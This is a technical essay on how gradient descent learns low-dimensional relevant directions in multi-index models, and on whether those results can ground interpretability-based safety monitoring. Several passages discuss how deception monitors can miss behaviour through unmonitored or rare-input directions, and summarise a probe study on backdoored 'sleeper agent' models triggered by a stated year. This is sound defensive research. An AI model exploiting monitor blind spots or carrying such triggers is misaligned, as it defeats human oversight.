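# Low-dimensional subspaces learned by gradient descent as a target for interpretability

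## Relevant directions, features and what a safety analysis asks for

Gradient descent trains a neural network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce its error on a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but not which aspects of the input the network comes to rely on. Two groups of researchers study how training determines those aspects. Learning theorists prove theorems about simple networks on artificial data, which they construct so that they know the right answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computations of networks that are already trained, mostly language models. Both groups describe their findings as a few directions, or a low-dimensional subspace, in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

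The overlap is interesting for AI safety because a model's outputs can conceal properties such as deception, which interpretability researchers hope to read from its internals instead. If gradient descent provably concentrates on a small subspace that researchers can compute, a safety analysis has a small, well-defined place to look. This inference holds only if "direction" means roughly the same thing in both fields, and in several respects it does not.

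### The multi-index model

Suppose an input x consists of 1,000 numbers, and its label y is the product of two weighted sums of them, y = z₁z₂. The sums are z₁ = u₁·x and z₂ = u₂·x, where u₁ and u₂ are fixed, perpendicular unit vectors. Moving x within the 998-dimensional subspace perpendicular to both vectors doesn't change the label.

This is a small case of a multi-index model, a target function of the form

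$$f(x) = g(Ux),$$

where x has d coordinates and U is a matrix with r rows, r being much smaller than d. Here d is 1,000, r is 2, and the rows of U are u₁ and u₂. The function g, which turns the measurements into the output, is the link function. The rows of U span the central subspace, in this case a plane, and any direction inside it is a relevant direction. Statisticians have used such models for decades. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace the newer interest to "feature learning", by which they mean estimating from data a map Φ such that f(x) = g(Φ(x)). In a multi-index model Φ is simply the linear map U.

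Most of the theory also assumes that the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, meaning that their coordinates are independent standard normal variables. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the inputs without their labels give no information about u₁ or u₂. How hard the directions are to find then depends on the link function g, through quantities such as the information exponent (the lowest degree above zero at which a particular polynomial expansion of g has a nonzero term).

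Even unlimited data cannot determine U itself. In the example, let s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then z₁z₂ = (s² − t²)/2, so the label can be described as a product of two measurements or as half the difference of two squares, and the descriptions agree on every input. They have only the plane in common. Bruna and Hsu therefore take the representation with the smallest r and treat its subspace as the quantity to estimate. This subspace is unique under mild conditions on the inputs, for instance if they can fall anywhere in an open convex region. They call it the index space or central mean subspace, "mean" because it concerns the average label for a given input. When the noise in the labels does not depend on the input, considering only the average does not change the subspace.

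How does one get from a function to its central subspace? The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the function's 1,000 partial derivatives at x, and it points the way the output rises fastest. Since f is flat in the 998 irrelevant directions, every gradient lies in the plane. Averaging the gradients is the obvious next step, and here it fails. The gradient at x is z₂u₁ + z₁u₂, and on Gaussian data z₁ and z₂ are negative as often as positive, so the average is zero. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging stops the cancellation. The result is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, a d-by-d matrix:

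$$\mathrm{AGOP}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\right] = U^\top\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla g(Ux)\,\nabla g(Ux)^\top\right] U.$$

The second equality follows from the chain rule. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that the range of this matrix is the central subspace except in degenerate cases. For the product z₁z₂, the matrix in the middle is the two-by-two identity, so the AGOP has eigenvalue 1 for every direction in the plane and 0 for every direction orthogonal to it. It therefore recovers the plane exactly but does not distinguish u₁ and u₂ from s and t.

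In practice f is unknown, so the analyst fits a predictor to n examples and averages the outer products of the predictor's gradients over the training inputs to estimate the AGOP. Statisticians worked with gradient outer products well before the current interest in neural networks. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* that the estimation error of a smoothed version shrinks like 1/√n, with a constant that depends on d. Their result holds for a general class of input distributions that includes the Gaussian and heavier-tailed ones. Recursive Feature Machines, a family of kernel methods, also use the AGOP to repeatedly reweight their inputs.

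### Activations and features

A language model turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at each layer. These vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the layers all add their results to one running vector per token, called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Most of the directions that interpretability researchers report are in this stream at a particular layer.

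A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as the text being a question or being about dogs. Definitions in the literature vary. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as a function of the text alone, which exists whether or not any model represents it.

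The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because finding a feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can be tested only after researchers specify the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset.

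Superposition is the storage of more features than the space has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be at right angles. Garg and colleagues give the cleanest account of how this could work. Suppose the activation vector is a sum h = Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its representation vector. To read feature i back out linearly, take the inner product of h with a probe vector bᵢ:

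$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

The last sum is interference from the other features. It stays small if few features are active at once and each bᵢ is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if there are m features and at most k are active on any input, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough for a fixed error tolerance, and nearly that many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of storable features therefore grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If the decoder can be nonlinear, only about k log(m/k) neurons are needed.

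Their analysis implies that the representation vector, which carries a feature, can differ from the probe vector, which reads it out. The representation vectors of different features can even be strongly correlated with each other, provided the probe vectors compensate. "The direction of a feature" could therefore mean either vector. This analysis shows what a network could do, but Barez and colleagues note that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

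Researchers find and use directions with three main tools. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, trained to read a labelled property from activations. In the simplest kind, the direction is the mean activation over positive examples minus the mean over negative ones. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, to test whether the output changes. Without using labels, a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, typically several times as many as the space has dimensions, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then have to work out what each dictionary entry responds to.

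### Two mismatches

The directions in the theory usually lie in input space, while those studied in interpretability lie in activation space. In the example, u₁ is a direction in the space of 1,000-number inputs. A direction v in the tenth layer of a language model defines a function of the input, v·h(x), where h(x) is the layer's activation vector. After ten layers of nonlinear processing, this function is highly nonlinear in x, and in general no single input direction corresponds to it. Text adds a further difficulty because tokens are discrete, so gradients can be taken only with respect to the vectors the model converts them into.

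Relevant directions and feature directions are in the same space only at the first layer, where the weights act directly on the input. A partial workaround at later layers is to treat the activations as the input to the remaining layers and compute an AGOP there. The formula allows this, but the theorems depend on assumptions about the input distribution. There is no reason to expect activations to follow an isotropic Gaussian, since earlier layers compute them from real text, and those layers were learning at the same time as the later ones.

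The second mismatch is that the training target determines the central subspace, while a researcher's labels determine a probe's direction. Suppose a third vector u₃ is perpendicular to u₁ and u₂. A linear probe trained on the raw inputs to predict u₃·x will succeed perfectly, because u₃·x is a linear function of x, even though the label y does not depend on u₃·x.

A poorly chosen label can also hide something that a model does represent linearly. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT-style model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. On the same activations, probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent, at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher who had tried only the colours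 would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. "Deceptive" is also a researcher's label. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which depends on deception only so far as deception changes what text comes next, and the model may make distinctions in this area that nobody has thought to label.

### Five tests

Suppose a developer wants to monitor one direction and raise an alarm when the model's activations move far along it, or wants to delete a subspace so that a dangerous behaviour disappears. A direction or subspace that is fit for such work should pass five tests:

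1. It separates individual features from each other.
2. It is complete, so that no part of the property lies outside it.
3. It excludes unrelated information.
4. The network's behaviour depends on it.
5. It covers behaviour that occurs only on rare inputs.

Separation matters because a deception detector that also responds to fiction will raise false alarms when people write stories. The plane in the z₁z₂ example is exactly the right one but provides no separation, because it doesn't show which of its directions are the individual measurements. In the steering literature, the corresponding property is called disentanglement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it as orthogonality between feature directions, so that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged, and notes that orthogonality is rarely perfect. The result of Garg and colleagues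 suggests a slightly different condition for keeping readings separate, which is that each feature's representation vector is nearly orthogonal to the *probe* vectors of the others.

Completeness and exclusion need to be measured together, since the whole activation space is trivially complete and a single narrow direction may exclude nearly everything. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests both. It samples points from a candidate representation of a concept such as animals, pushes the model's activations towards those points, and examines the resulting text. The text should be only about animals if the representation is exclusive, and should include a variety of animals, not just mammals, if it is complete. For the training target, the central subspace does well on both by definition, because it is the smallest subspace that contains everything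 relevant. There is no such guarantee for a concept that a researcher has named. Barez and colleagues note that a single direction can steer refusal, the tendency of a model to turn down harmful requests, but that this does not make the direction the only representation of refusal or an exhaustive one. Incompleteness is the dangerous kind of failure for a monitor, because the behaviour can continue through the unmonitored part of the representation.

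Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A network has formed a representation if a linear readout predicts the feature to within some tolerance. It uses the representation if replacing it with an altered one produces the corresponding change in the output. A good probe establishes only that the representation has formed, not that the output depends on it. To test use, Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much of a behaviour disappears when the researcher overwrites a component (necessity), how much survives when the researcher overwrites everything else (sufficiency), and how far the effect is confined to that behaviour (specificity). The theory's tools have an advantage over a probe here, because an AGOP computed from the trained network, rather than from the target, already measures what the output responds to. However, it measures the response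 to very small changes, while steering makes large ones.

The AGOP does poorly on the rare-input test because it averages over inputs. Suppose the running example has a hidden trigger. A third measurement z₃ = u₃·x contributes z₃ − 5 to the label when it exceeds 5, and nothing otherwise. On Gaussian data, z₃ exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million inputs. The central subspace now has three dimensions, and in principle the AGOP still contains u₃, but the AGOP's eigenvalues are 1, 1 and roughly 0.0000003. An analyst with a million samples has about a one in four chance of seeing any triggered input, and an analyst who keeps only the large eigenvalues will discard the trigger as noise.

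Probes can sometimes detect rare behaviours. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. They derived the probe's direction from pairs of generic prompts, for example a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered yes in one and no in the other. None of these prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probe ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result is encouraging for this planted backdoor, but it is unclear whether a rare behaviour that nobody planted would leave so wide a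 gap.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation to bound the influence of whatever an interpretability tool discards. Renormalisation is the method physicists use to remove fine detail while keeping track of its effects. The proposal is still a research agenda, and does not yet include a method that gives such bounds for a language model.

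Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for interpretability claims: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Completeness is how much of a behaviour the identified parts explain. Causal validity covers dependence and, through specificity, much of exclusion. Stability means that a finding survives a change of random seed or a rephrased prompt, and it is reasonable to require this for any of the five tests above. None of their criteria specifically addresses rare inputs. The closest is a coverage score, the fraction of prompts on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect, but a behaviour missing from the collected prompts cannot lower this score.

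### The case for a theoretical foundation

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue most explicitly for bringing deep learning theory and interpretability together. They call the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics", and want it to be to interpretability what physics is to biology. They say interpretability research rests on four often unstated assumptions: that features correspond to directions (linear representability), that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network (locality), that each is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity), and that complex computations are built from simpler modules (compositionality). A mathematical theory could state these assumptions precisely, determine where they hold or fail, and show in what sense they follow from the training process and the statistics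 of the data.

They include multi-index models among the solvable settings, along with deep linear networks and kernel regression. They compare such settings to the hydrogen atom in physics, which is simple enough to calculate and provides intuition about harder cases. They can also point to several structures that interpretability researchers found first and theorists have since studied, including the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern and the Fourier features that networks develop when they learn modular arithmetic.

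They acknowledge that much of classical deep learning theory has relied on "highly simplified data models", which leaves a gap between its predictions and what networks do in practice. The solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights each describe only part of learning, and no framework unifies them. Their open problems include how to define a feature formally and what a theory of natural data would look like. They also say the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, which is reasonable in physics but poorly suited to the rare-input test.

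Of the four assumptions, linear representability looks closest to what multi-index theory already covers, but the match is only partial because the theorist assumes linearity by choosing a target of the form g(Ux). A proof that gradient descent finds U can establish that gradient descent will find the relevant directions when the answer depends on only a few, and how much data that takes. It is not evidence that a language model stores honesty along a line.

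## What is proved for Gaussian data

Most theorems about multi-index models give the number of labelled examples a method needs to find the relevant directions, as a function of the input dimension d. This number depends strongly on the link function. For example, in 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent that uses each example once needs on the order of a thousand examples to find u when the label is (u·x)³, but on the order of a million when the label is (u·x)³ − 3(u·x).

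### The information exponent

With a single relevant direction, the label is y = g(z), where z = u·x and u is a unit vector. The learner is one neuron that computes g(w·x), where w is also a unit vector. The neuron already has the right link function g, so training only has to turn w towards u. The overlap m = w·u measures progress. It is 0 when the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide.

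Hermite polynomials make the neuron's error easy to calculate. The first four, He₁ to He₄, are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. When z is a standard normal variable, each has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the others. Dividing Heₖ by √(k!) gives hₖ, which has variance one. Any link function with finite variance is a weighted sum g = Σ αₖhₖ, with coefficients αₖ = E[g(z)hₖ(z)]. This is like splitting a sound into frequencies, with the degree k corresponding to the frequency.

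The measurements u·x and w·x are standard normal variables with correlation m. For such a pair, the average of hⱼ(u·x)hₖ(w·x) is mᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise, so the cross terms in the squared error vanish. As Bruna and Hsu explain, the average error then depends on w only through m:

$$L(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[(g(u\cdot x) - g(w\cdot x))^2\right] = 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\alpha_k^2\,(1 - m^k), \qquad -L'(m) = 2\sum_{k\ge 1} k\,\alpha_k^2\, m^{k-1}.$$

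Gradient descent follows the slope −L′(m), and m is tiny at the start of training. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which is 0.03 when d is 1,000. The term of lowest degree therefore dominates, and the slope is proportional to m^(k−1), where k, the information exponent, is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient. In 1,000 dimensions, m^(k−1) starts at 1 for k = 1, about 0.03 for k = 2, and 0.001 for k = 3.

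### From slopes to sample counts

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out what these slopes cost in data. They studied online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one step per example and never returns to an example. Their version also rescales w to length one after each step. With steps of size δ/d, the overlap changes roughly as

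$$m_{t+1} \approx m_t + \frac{\delta}{d}\,c\,m_t^{k-1} + \text{noise},$$

where c is a constant. The noise is there because each step uses the gradient for one example instead of the average gradient.

The exponent in the sample count comes from balancing the drift against the noise. The noise has mean zero and size about δ/d per step, so over T steps it adds up to about δ√T/d. If that sum exceeds the initial overlap of 1/√d, it can overwhelm the signal, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). For k of 3 or more, the drift needs about (d/δ)·d^((k−2)/2) steps to raise the overlap to a constant. Substituting the largest allowed δ and solving for T gives T ≈ d^(k−1).

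Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online SGD succeeds with on the order of d examples for k = 1, d times one or two factors of log d for k = 2, and d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, for k ≥ 3. They also prove that with fewer examples, the overlap stays near zero throughout.

They call the long, flat initial stretch the search phase. It ends with weak recovery, when the overlap m reaches some fixed value above chance. Raising m from there to nearly 1 takes only order d more examples, whatever the information exponent k. When k is 2 or more, nearly all the data are therefore used to reach weak recovery.

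The link He₃(z) = z³ − 3z has no Hermite component of degree one or two, so its information exponent is 3. With d = 1,000, one-pass SGD needs about d² = 10⁶ examples to learn it, ignoring constants and logarithms. The cube z³ equals He₃ + 3He₁, and because it has a degree-one component, SGD needs only on the order of d examples. Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD with both links and with z² on the same 90 million inputs in 3,000 dimensions, and found that recovery times differed greatly. In runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 with the true direction, 1.5 million examples were ample for both z² and z³ − 3z.

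For odd k, a run succeeds only if it starts with a positive overlap, which happens half the time. Otherwise it drifts to zero overlap and can stay there. The analysis also assumes that the neuron has the correct link function, which no real network is given. If the learner's link has coefficients βₖ and the target's has αₖ, the products αₖβₖ replace αₖ² in the slope, and they can be negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give a case in which the loss at overlap m is m⁴ − m² plus a constant. SGD then settles at an overlap of 1/√2. This counts as weak recovery, but an interpretability researcher who read off w would get a vector 45 degrees away from the true direction.

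The exponent depends on which coefficients are zero, not on how large the others are. The hidden trigger introduced earlier, which acts only when z₃ exceeds 5, has a degree-one component and so falls in the easiest class. But that component's coefficient equals the probability of a triggered input, about 0.0000003. The simplest estimator for this class averages y·x over the data, and in 1,000 dimensions it would need around 10¹⁶ examples before u₃ stood out from the noise. The theorems fix the link function and let d grow, so a direction that matters only on rare inputs can belong to the easy class and still require too many examples to find in practice.

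### Transforming the label

The million examples for He₃ reflect a limit of the method, since far fewer contain enough information. A brute-force search through all directions would need only order d examples, but an impossible amount of computing time. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, trace the inefficiency to the squared loss. The gradient of (f(x) − y)² is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the label enters only as a factor multiplying some function of x. Training can therefore detect only correlations between y and functions of x. For He₃, the correlations with all polynomials of degree one and two are zero.

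Squaring the label changes this. If y = z³ − 3z, then y² = z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z². The second, fourth, sixth and eighth moments of a standard normal variable are 1, 3, 15 and 105, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y^2(z^2-1)\right] = (105 - 90 + 27) - (15 - 18 + 9) = 42 - 6 = 36.$$

The squared label has a degree-two component, so the average of y²(xxᵀ − I) over the data has expectation 36uuᵀ, whose top eigenvector is u. With the very largest labels capped, estimating u this way takes on the order of d examples, so thousands in 1,000 dimensions instead of a million.

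Another transformation of the label exposes a signal of degree one. It replaces labels above 2 with 1, labels below −2 with −1, and all other labels with 0. When z is between −2 and 2, so is y. Therefore y can be above 2 only when z is above 2, and below −2 only when z is below −2. The average product of the new label and z is about 0.11, which is small but not zero.

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree k at which the average of hₖ(z), given the label, is not always zero. The name refers to reasoning from the label back to the input that generated it. The generative exponent of He₃ is 1. For any polynomial of one measurement it is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even.

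The three kinds of method compare as follows for the link He₃, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD on the squared loss | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Best method using only correlations with y | d^(3/2) | 32,000 |
| Methods that transform the label | d | 1,000 |

One way to reach the middle row is to smooth the loss by averaging it over nearby weight vectors. Damian and colleagues prove that, in general, a method that can choose any transformation needs on the order of d examples if the generative exponent k* is 1 or 2, and d^(k*/2) if it is larger. Some smooth functions are hard even by this measure, such as the link z²e^(−z²), which has k* = 4 and so needs on the order of d² examples.

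An explicit algorithm achieves the upper bound. The lower bound holds for methods that access the data only through noisy averages (statistical queries) and for tests that are low-degree polynomials of the data. Many theorists conjecture that these polynomial tests are as good as any efficient algorithm when the labels are noisy. Without noise, there are known exceptions, such as lattice-reduction algorithms that exploit periodic link functions.

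*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can create a wide gap between what the data determine and what efficient methods find, even in a regime that looks favourable.

### How ordinary training gets the same effect

Engineers don't usually square their labels before training a network, but using an example twice can do something similar. Take a neuron with activation function σ, whose output is still close to zero. A gradient step on the example (x, y) with step size η changes its weights from w to w + ηyσ′(w·x)x. Now show it the same example again. Its input has moved from w·x to

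$$w\cdot x + \eta\, y\, \sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of c/d shifts the neuron's input by about cyσ′(w·x), which does not shrink as d grows. The second gradient on the same example is proportional to y times σ′ at the shifted input, and expanding it gives a term in y², although the algorithm never explicitly squares the label. On a fresh example x′, the shift would be negligible because it would contain x·x′, which is only about √d, instead of ‖x‖².

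This requires a large enough step size. If η is much smaller than 1/d, the shift disappears and only correlations with y remain. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows sharp transitions of this sort, where the learning rate determines whether the information exponent or the generative exponent governs SGD.

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises theorems that several groups have proved about data reuse. Lee, Oko and colleagues proved in 2024 that networks that reuse data learn single-index targets with a generative exponent of at most 2 from roughly d examples. For targets that depend on several directions, Arnaboldi and colleagues showed that on the order of d log² d examples are enough for weak recovery of the subspace.

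The other route is to change the loss. While the network's output is near zero, the gradient depends on the label only through ℓ′(0, y), the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For the squared loss, this derivative is a multiple of y. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, it is a capped version of y, which is a nonlinear transformation of the label.

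Zhang and colleagues tested this on the target h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂), which has an information exponent of 4 but a generative exponent of 2. They trained small networks in 200, 300 and 500 dimensions and recorded the best cosine similarity between any neuron's weights and a true direction. With the squared loss, this similarity stayed near 0 even with 80 examples per dimension. With the Huber loss, it rose from near 0 to near 1 at around 20 examples per dimension, for all three input dimensions. The data and architecture were the same, so whether the relevant directions appeared in the weights depended on the loss, which engineers usually choose for robustness to outliers.

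### Staircases and leaps

When a target depends on several directions, the ones a network has already found can make the others easier to find. For example, z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ have the same central subspace, but the extra terms in the second target can make its directions easier to find.

For the product alone, the gradient that turns a neuron towards the third direction is proportional to m₁m₂, the product of its overlaps with the other two. At the start, m₁m₂ is about 1/d, or 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions. The same is true for the other two directions, so all three overlaps are stuck near zero. The information exponent is 3, and one-pass training needs order d² examples.

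In the longer target, the term z₁ turns neurons towards the first direction at a rate that does not shrink with d. Once m₁ is substantial, the term z₁z₂ produces a gradient towards the second direction proportional to m₁. Once m₂ is also substantial, the term z₁z₂z₃ produces a gradient towards the third direction proportional to m₁m₂. Each stage is as easy as a problem with information exponent 1, and order d examples are enough to learn the whole target.

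Abbe and colleagues called such functions staircases and measured the height of their steps by leap complexity. The calculation starts with no known directions. Each round finds the lowest degree at which the label correlates with polynomials of the remaining measurements, allowing the correlation to depend on the measurements already known, and then adds the directions that this reveals. The leap complexity is the largest degree found in any round. The degrees are 1, 1 and 1 for z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, while z₁z₂z₃ has a single leap of 3. According to Bruna and Hsu, gradient methods learn a certain class of generalised staircases from about d^(L−1) examples when the largest leap L is 2 or more. Zhang and colleagues quote the looser figure d^L from the same line of work.

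During training, the network passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient nearly vanishes, and learns new directions each time it leaves one. This matters for the completeness test because a network inspected between two of these leaps has learned only some of the relevant directions. Its AGOP would show a clean low-dimensional subspace, with no sign that more directions are about to appear.

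*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) combines staircases with label transformations, allowing any function of the label and the measurements already found at each stage. The generative leap exponent k* is the largest degree still needed at any stage. The paper proves that order d examples are enough if k* is at most 2, and order d^(k*/2) if it is larger, with a matching lower bound for low-degree polynomial methods. Its algorithm does not require knowing the link function. It weights each pair of examples according to how similar their labels are and extracts the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. It then adds the measurements along those directions to the labels and repeats the process.

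The bare product z₁z₂z₃ becomes easy under this definition. Squaring the label gives z₁²z₂²z₃², and E[y²(zᵢ² − 1)] = 2 for each of the three measurements. Order d examples are therefore enough to recover the whole subspace at once, but not the individual directions within it, because the three values are equal.

All polynomials have a generative leap of at most 2, as do intersections of half-spaces and ReLU networks of any depth that depend on a fixed number of input directions. (A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.) The function sign(z₁z₂z₃) is an exception. It takes only two values, so any transformation only shifts and rescales it. Its generative leap therefore stays at 3, which corresponds to order d^(3/2) examples.

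*The Generative Leap* includes a proof that the hard cases are fragile, since replacing the measurements by almost any linear mixture of themselves brings k* down to 2 or less. So for "most" targets, recovering the central subspace takes a number of examples proportional to d. But the constant of proportionality can be huge, which Damian and colleagues illustrate with the label z₁² + … + z₍ᵣ₋₁₎² + sign(z₁z₂⋯zᵣ). The squares make it possible to find the span of the first r − 1 directions from relatively few examples, but finding the last direction requires the correct axes within that span, which the squares do not determine. They conjecture that the total number of examples needed grows exponentially in r. Theorists treat r as a small constant, which would not be possible for a language model with thousands of features.

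### Gradient descent as power iteration

*The Generative Leap* shows what a purpose-built algorithm can do. Zhang and colleagues prove that a standard two-layer network trained by gradient descent comes close, for targets whose directions all become visible at once. The network is f(x) = Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Its first-layer weights start out tiny and random, and its neurons come in pairs with opposite output weights, so that the initial output is zero. The proof follows the first layer through these steps:

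1. While the output stays near zero, each example affects the gradient through the number ℓᵢ = ℓ′(0, yᵢ).
2. The activation function satisfies σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1, so for small weights σ′(wⱼ·x) is approximately wⱼ·x. The gradient for neuron j is then approximately aⱼΣ̂wⱼ, where Σ̂ is the label-weighted covariance:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

3. With weight decay set to cancel the old weights, each step replaces wⱼ by a multiple of Σ̂wⱼ. This is power iteration, the standard method for finding the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly.
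4. With unlimited data, Σ̂ would have only r nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors would span the central subspace. With n examples it also has noise eigenvalues of size about √(d/n) in all other directions.
5. After T steps, training of the first layer stops. The second layer then trains on fresh data, using whatever directions the first layer has found.

If T is too small, the weights are still mostly noise when training stops. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is scaled to 1 and the smallest relevant one is 1/κ. A random starting vector has about 1/√d of its length along any relevant direction and nearly all of it in irrelevant ones. After T steps, the weakest relevant component has shrunk to κ^(−T)/√d and the noise to (d/n)^(T/2). This component exceeds the noise if n is at least about κ²d^(1+1/T). A single step therefore needs on the order of d² examples, and more steps bring the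 number closer to d.

Training for too long causes the opposite problem. In the target x₁² + ½x₂², which Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, the two relevant eigenvalues differ by a factor of 2, so each step halves the second direction relative to the first. After ten steps it is at about a thousandth. Eventually every neuron points along x₁, and the second layer cannot reconstruct x₂. Errors in the estimated eigenvectors make this worse, because the strong direction leaks into the estimate of the weak one. Controlling the leakage requires n to be at least about d log d · T²κ^(2T), which grows quickly with T.

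The best compromise is T ≈ √(log d / log κ), about three or four steps for d = 1,000 and κ = 2. The number of samples n then grows like d, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. These factors can still be large. One is about 80 here, and another, (log d)², is about 48. The theorem therefore describes growth at very large d but doesn't give a usable estimate of n for a network of ordinary size.

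Zhang and colleagues trained both layers of a four-neuron network together on this target, using the Adam optimiser and without stopping the first layer early. They searched for the smallest exponent α such that n = d^α examples were enough, and found that it fell towards 1 as d grew. Since a predictor that ignored x₂ would have a squared error of 0.2, the runs that got below 0.1 must have found both directions. This supports their suggestion that joint training finds a suitable stopping time by itself, at least when the weaker direction is half as strong as the other. A direction 100 times weaker would be a much harder test, and an analyst checking for completeness would worry about missing such a direction.

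The theorem's assumptions are:

- The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the label is a noiseless polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of measurements.
- The activation function is smooth, behaves like a quadratic near zero, and can approximate any power of its input when combined over different biases.
- The loss is convex in the prediction and has bounded derivatives. The squared loss is allowed under an extra condition on the activation function.
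- The numbers ℓᵢ have mean zero.
- The expected label-weighted covariance has rank r, and its nonzero eigenvalues are positive and within a constant factor of each other.
- The initial weights are extremely small, and the two layers train one after the other on separate data.

Zhang and colleagues consider the rank condition the substantial one. It requires a single transformation of the label, ℓ′(0, y), which the loss determines, to reveal every relevant direction through second-degree correlations. This excludes targets where some directions become visible only after others are known. It also excludes He₃ under the usual losses (squared, absolute and Huber). These losses treat positive and negative errors alike, so ℓ′(0, y) is an odd function of y. Since y is an odd function of z, the average of ℓ′(0, y)(z² − 1) is zero. Covering He₃ would require an asymmetric loss or a proof that also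 used its degree-one signal.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a complementary result that Montanari and Wang obtained at about the same time. Montanari and Wang analyse gradient descent without the layer-by-layer schedule and determine the exact ratio n/d at which a network begins to find its first hard direction. They prove only weak recovery of part of the subspace.

### Lower bounds for standard SGD

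Most proofs that gradient descent fails on some target use the statistical query model, in which an adversary may add small errors to every average the learner uses. The noise in SGD comes from sampling, not from an adversary, so these proofs can rule out targets that SGD can learn. For example, no statistical-query method can efficiently learn parities (whether the sum of some hidden subset of bits is even or odd), but Abbe and Sandon constructed an artificial network that learns them by SGD. Ben Arous and colleagues' result avoids this problem but assumes small steps and weights confined to a sphere.

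*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves lower bounds for unmodified SGD with one fresh example per step. For a single neuron, every update is a multiple of the current input. If these multiples were constants, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with u would remain around 1/√d. Barzilai and Shamir show that this stays approximately true as long as the average gradient is small and the updates are not dominated by rare, enormous gradients. At overlap m, the average gradient is at most about m^(k−1). Accumulated noise hides it for roughly m^(−2(k−1)) steps, which is d^(k−1) steps when m = 1/√d. This is the same exponent as before, but the result does not require constraining the weights to the sphere and allows steps as large as about 1/√d.

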